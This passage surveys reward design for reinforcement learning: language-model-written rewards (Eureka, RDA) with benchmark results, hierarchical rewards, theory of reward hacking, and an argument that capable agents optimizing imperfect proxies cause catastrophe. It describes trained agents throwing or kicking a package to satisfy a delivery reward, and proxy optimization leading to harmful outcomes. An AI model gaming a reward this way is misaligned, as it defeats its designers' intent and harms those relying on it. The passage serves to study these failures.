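Language models can write reward functions as code. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains an agent on each one and selects the best candidates. It then gives the model statistics on the reward terms, and the model writes improved versions.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that these statistics can hide serious mistakes. A simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Agents trained on earlier rewards kicked or threw the package instead. Eureka's reward led to throwing, which counted as success because the package reached the target. For the benchmark's hand-written reward, the paper is inconsistent, in one place counting the delivery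 as successful and in another saying that the humanoid reached the package but didn't deliver it.

Their own system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses GPT-5, which can analyse images as well as text, to divide the instruction into subtasks and write several candidate rewards. After the system trains an agent on each reward, GPT-5 examines videos of the results, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. It then revises both the subtasks and the reward code. The researchers ran this process for five rounds.

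In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package and pushed it with its body. The model gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and rewrote the pushing reward. The new code multiplied the reward by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so the humanoid earned nothing for pushing unless both hands touched the package. Early in the process, the humanoid was already delivering the package every time, but its alignment score was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

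The alignment score is another language model's rating, from videos, of how well the behaviour matched the instruction. The model used was GPT-4.1. Success means that the robot reached the goal according to the benchmark's own check. The table gives the averages.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
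| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA and Eureka performed similarly on the short tabletop tasks. On the longer humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions much better but was slightly less successful. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka succeeds more often on some tasks.

Further tests on two of the tasks suggest that the videos accounted for most of the improvement. Adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised its alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks then had little effect on alignment but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. These gains required a lot of training, up to 40 runs for the version with eight candidates per round. With one candidate per round, success was only 0.20.

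The alignment scores call for caution because OpenAI developed both the model that revised the rewards and the model that judged the results, so the two may miss the same mistakes. The comparison with hand-written rewards is also not quite fair on the humanoid tasks. The benchmark had no written instructions, so the researchers wrote them, and the people who designed the benchmark's rewards had not been trying to satisfy that wording. RDA also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

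RDA replaces a programmed task metric with a model's judgement of videos, so it can check requirements that are hard to program, such as pushing gently. This works only if the model judges the videos correctly and the instruction mentions the requirements that matter.

Instructions for long tasks often specify the order of the subtasks and how to do each one. Someone might ask a household robot to clean the kitchen before the bathroom and to move slowly while carrying dishes. An ordinary reward depends only on the state and action, which may not show what subtask the robot is doing or what it did before. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses two rewards instead. A high-level reward for choosing the next subtask can depend on the previous one, and a low-level reward for each action can depend on the current subtask.

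Qian and colleagues prove that this pair of rewards can express more than a single ordinary reward can. This is because the reward can use extra information, much as including the last action in the state solved the XOR task. Their system uses a language model to write both rewards from an instruction. In experiments, the agents completed their tasks and followed the instructions better than agents with ordinary rewards. However, the designer must already have a reward for the task and another for completing each subtask. The language model adds preferences about how to do the work.

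### How accurate does a proxy have to be?

With any of these methods, the designer still has to specify what matters, through tiers, tests, instructions or examples of good behaviour. The resulting reward is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. For AI alignment, it matters how imperfect a proxy can be before optimizing it becomes harmful.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can increase the expected proxy return while decreasing the expected true return. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

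The earlier robot with one parcel shows how demanding this is. Its true rewards were 10 for delivering the parcel, 5 for returning it to the depot and −100 for dropping it in the river. Suppose a proxy gives 10, 5 and −10, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. A robot that always returns the parcel gets 5 under both rewards. A robot that delivers 90% of parcels and drops 10% in the river averages 8 under the proxy but −1 under the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward by 3 while lowering the true reward by 6.

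The general proof works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards' weights differ in a way that affects the ranking of policies, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. This argument needs a continuous range of policies. If an agent can choose only from a finite set, such as policies that never act at random, there are usually safe proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward. In the example, the proxy is safe if the robot must always choose the same outcome.

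The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a harmful policy. Delivering every parcel is optimal under both of the robot's rewards, so a perfect optimizer would do no damage. Many useful proxies are hackable in this sense.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the case this theorem leaves open, in which a very capable agent finds the best policy for an imperfect proxy. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but they leave the agent free to use extreme methods. Imitating human actions is an example of a non-consequentialist objective.

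Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents that don't know what the designer wants. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment either. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second agent understands the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot of this kind might make the world unrecognizable. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two agents' outcomes.

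Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy reward contains a very large amount of information, measured in bits, about the true reward. If people choose between pairs of outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit, so a million choices provide at most a million bits. They argue that a safe proxy would require an impractically large number of choices.

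The model depends on several demanding assumptions. The agent must know its environment and find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy must stay fixed and, given the true reward, provide no further information about the environment. The argument also assumes that optimizing an unrelated reward nearly always produces an outcome far worse than the present situation. This is a claim about the world, and the danger would be much smaller if people were content with a wide range of outcomes.

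Under these conditions, an agent causes harm because it is competent. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid as before. If it makes random changes, they are unlikely to be accepted, so it can't do much damage. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

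This argument still applies to better methods for finding weights or writing rewards if they end with a fixed reward for outcomes that leaves out too much. It applies less directly to an agent that can revise its objective by asking people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be important, because an agent that can identify which parts of its reward are uncertain could ask the designer about lava before deciding whether to cross it.
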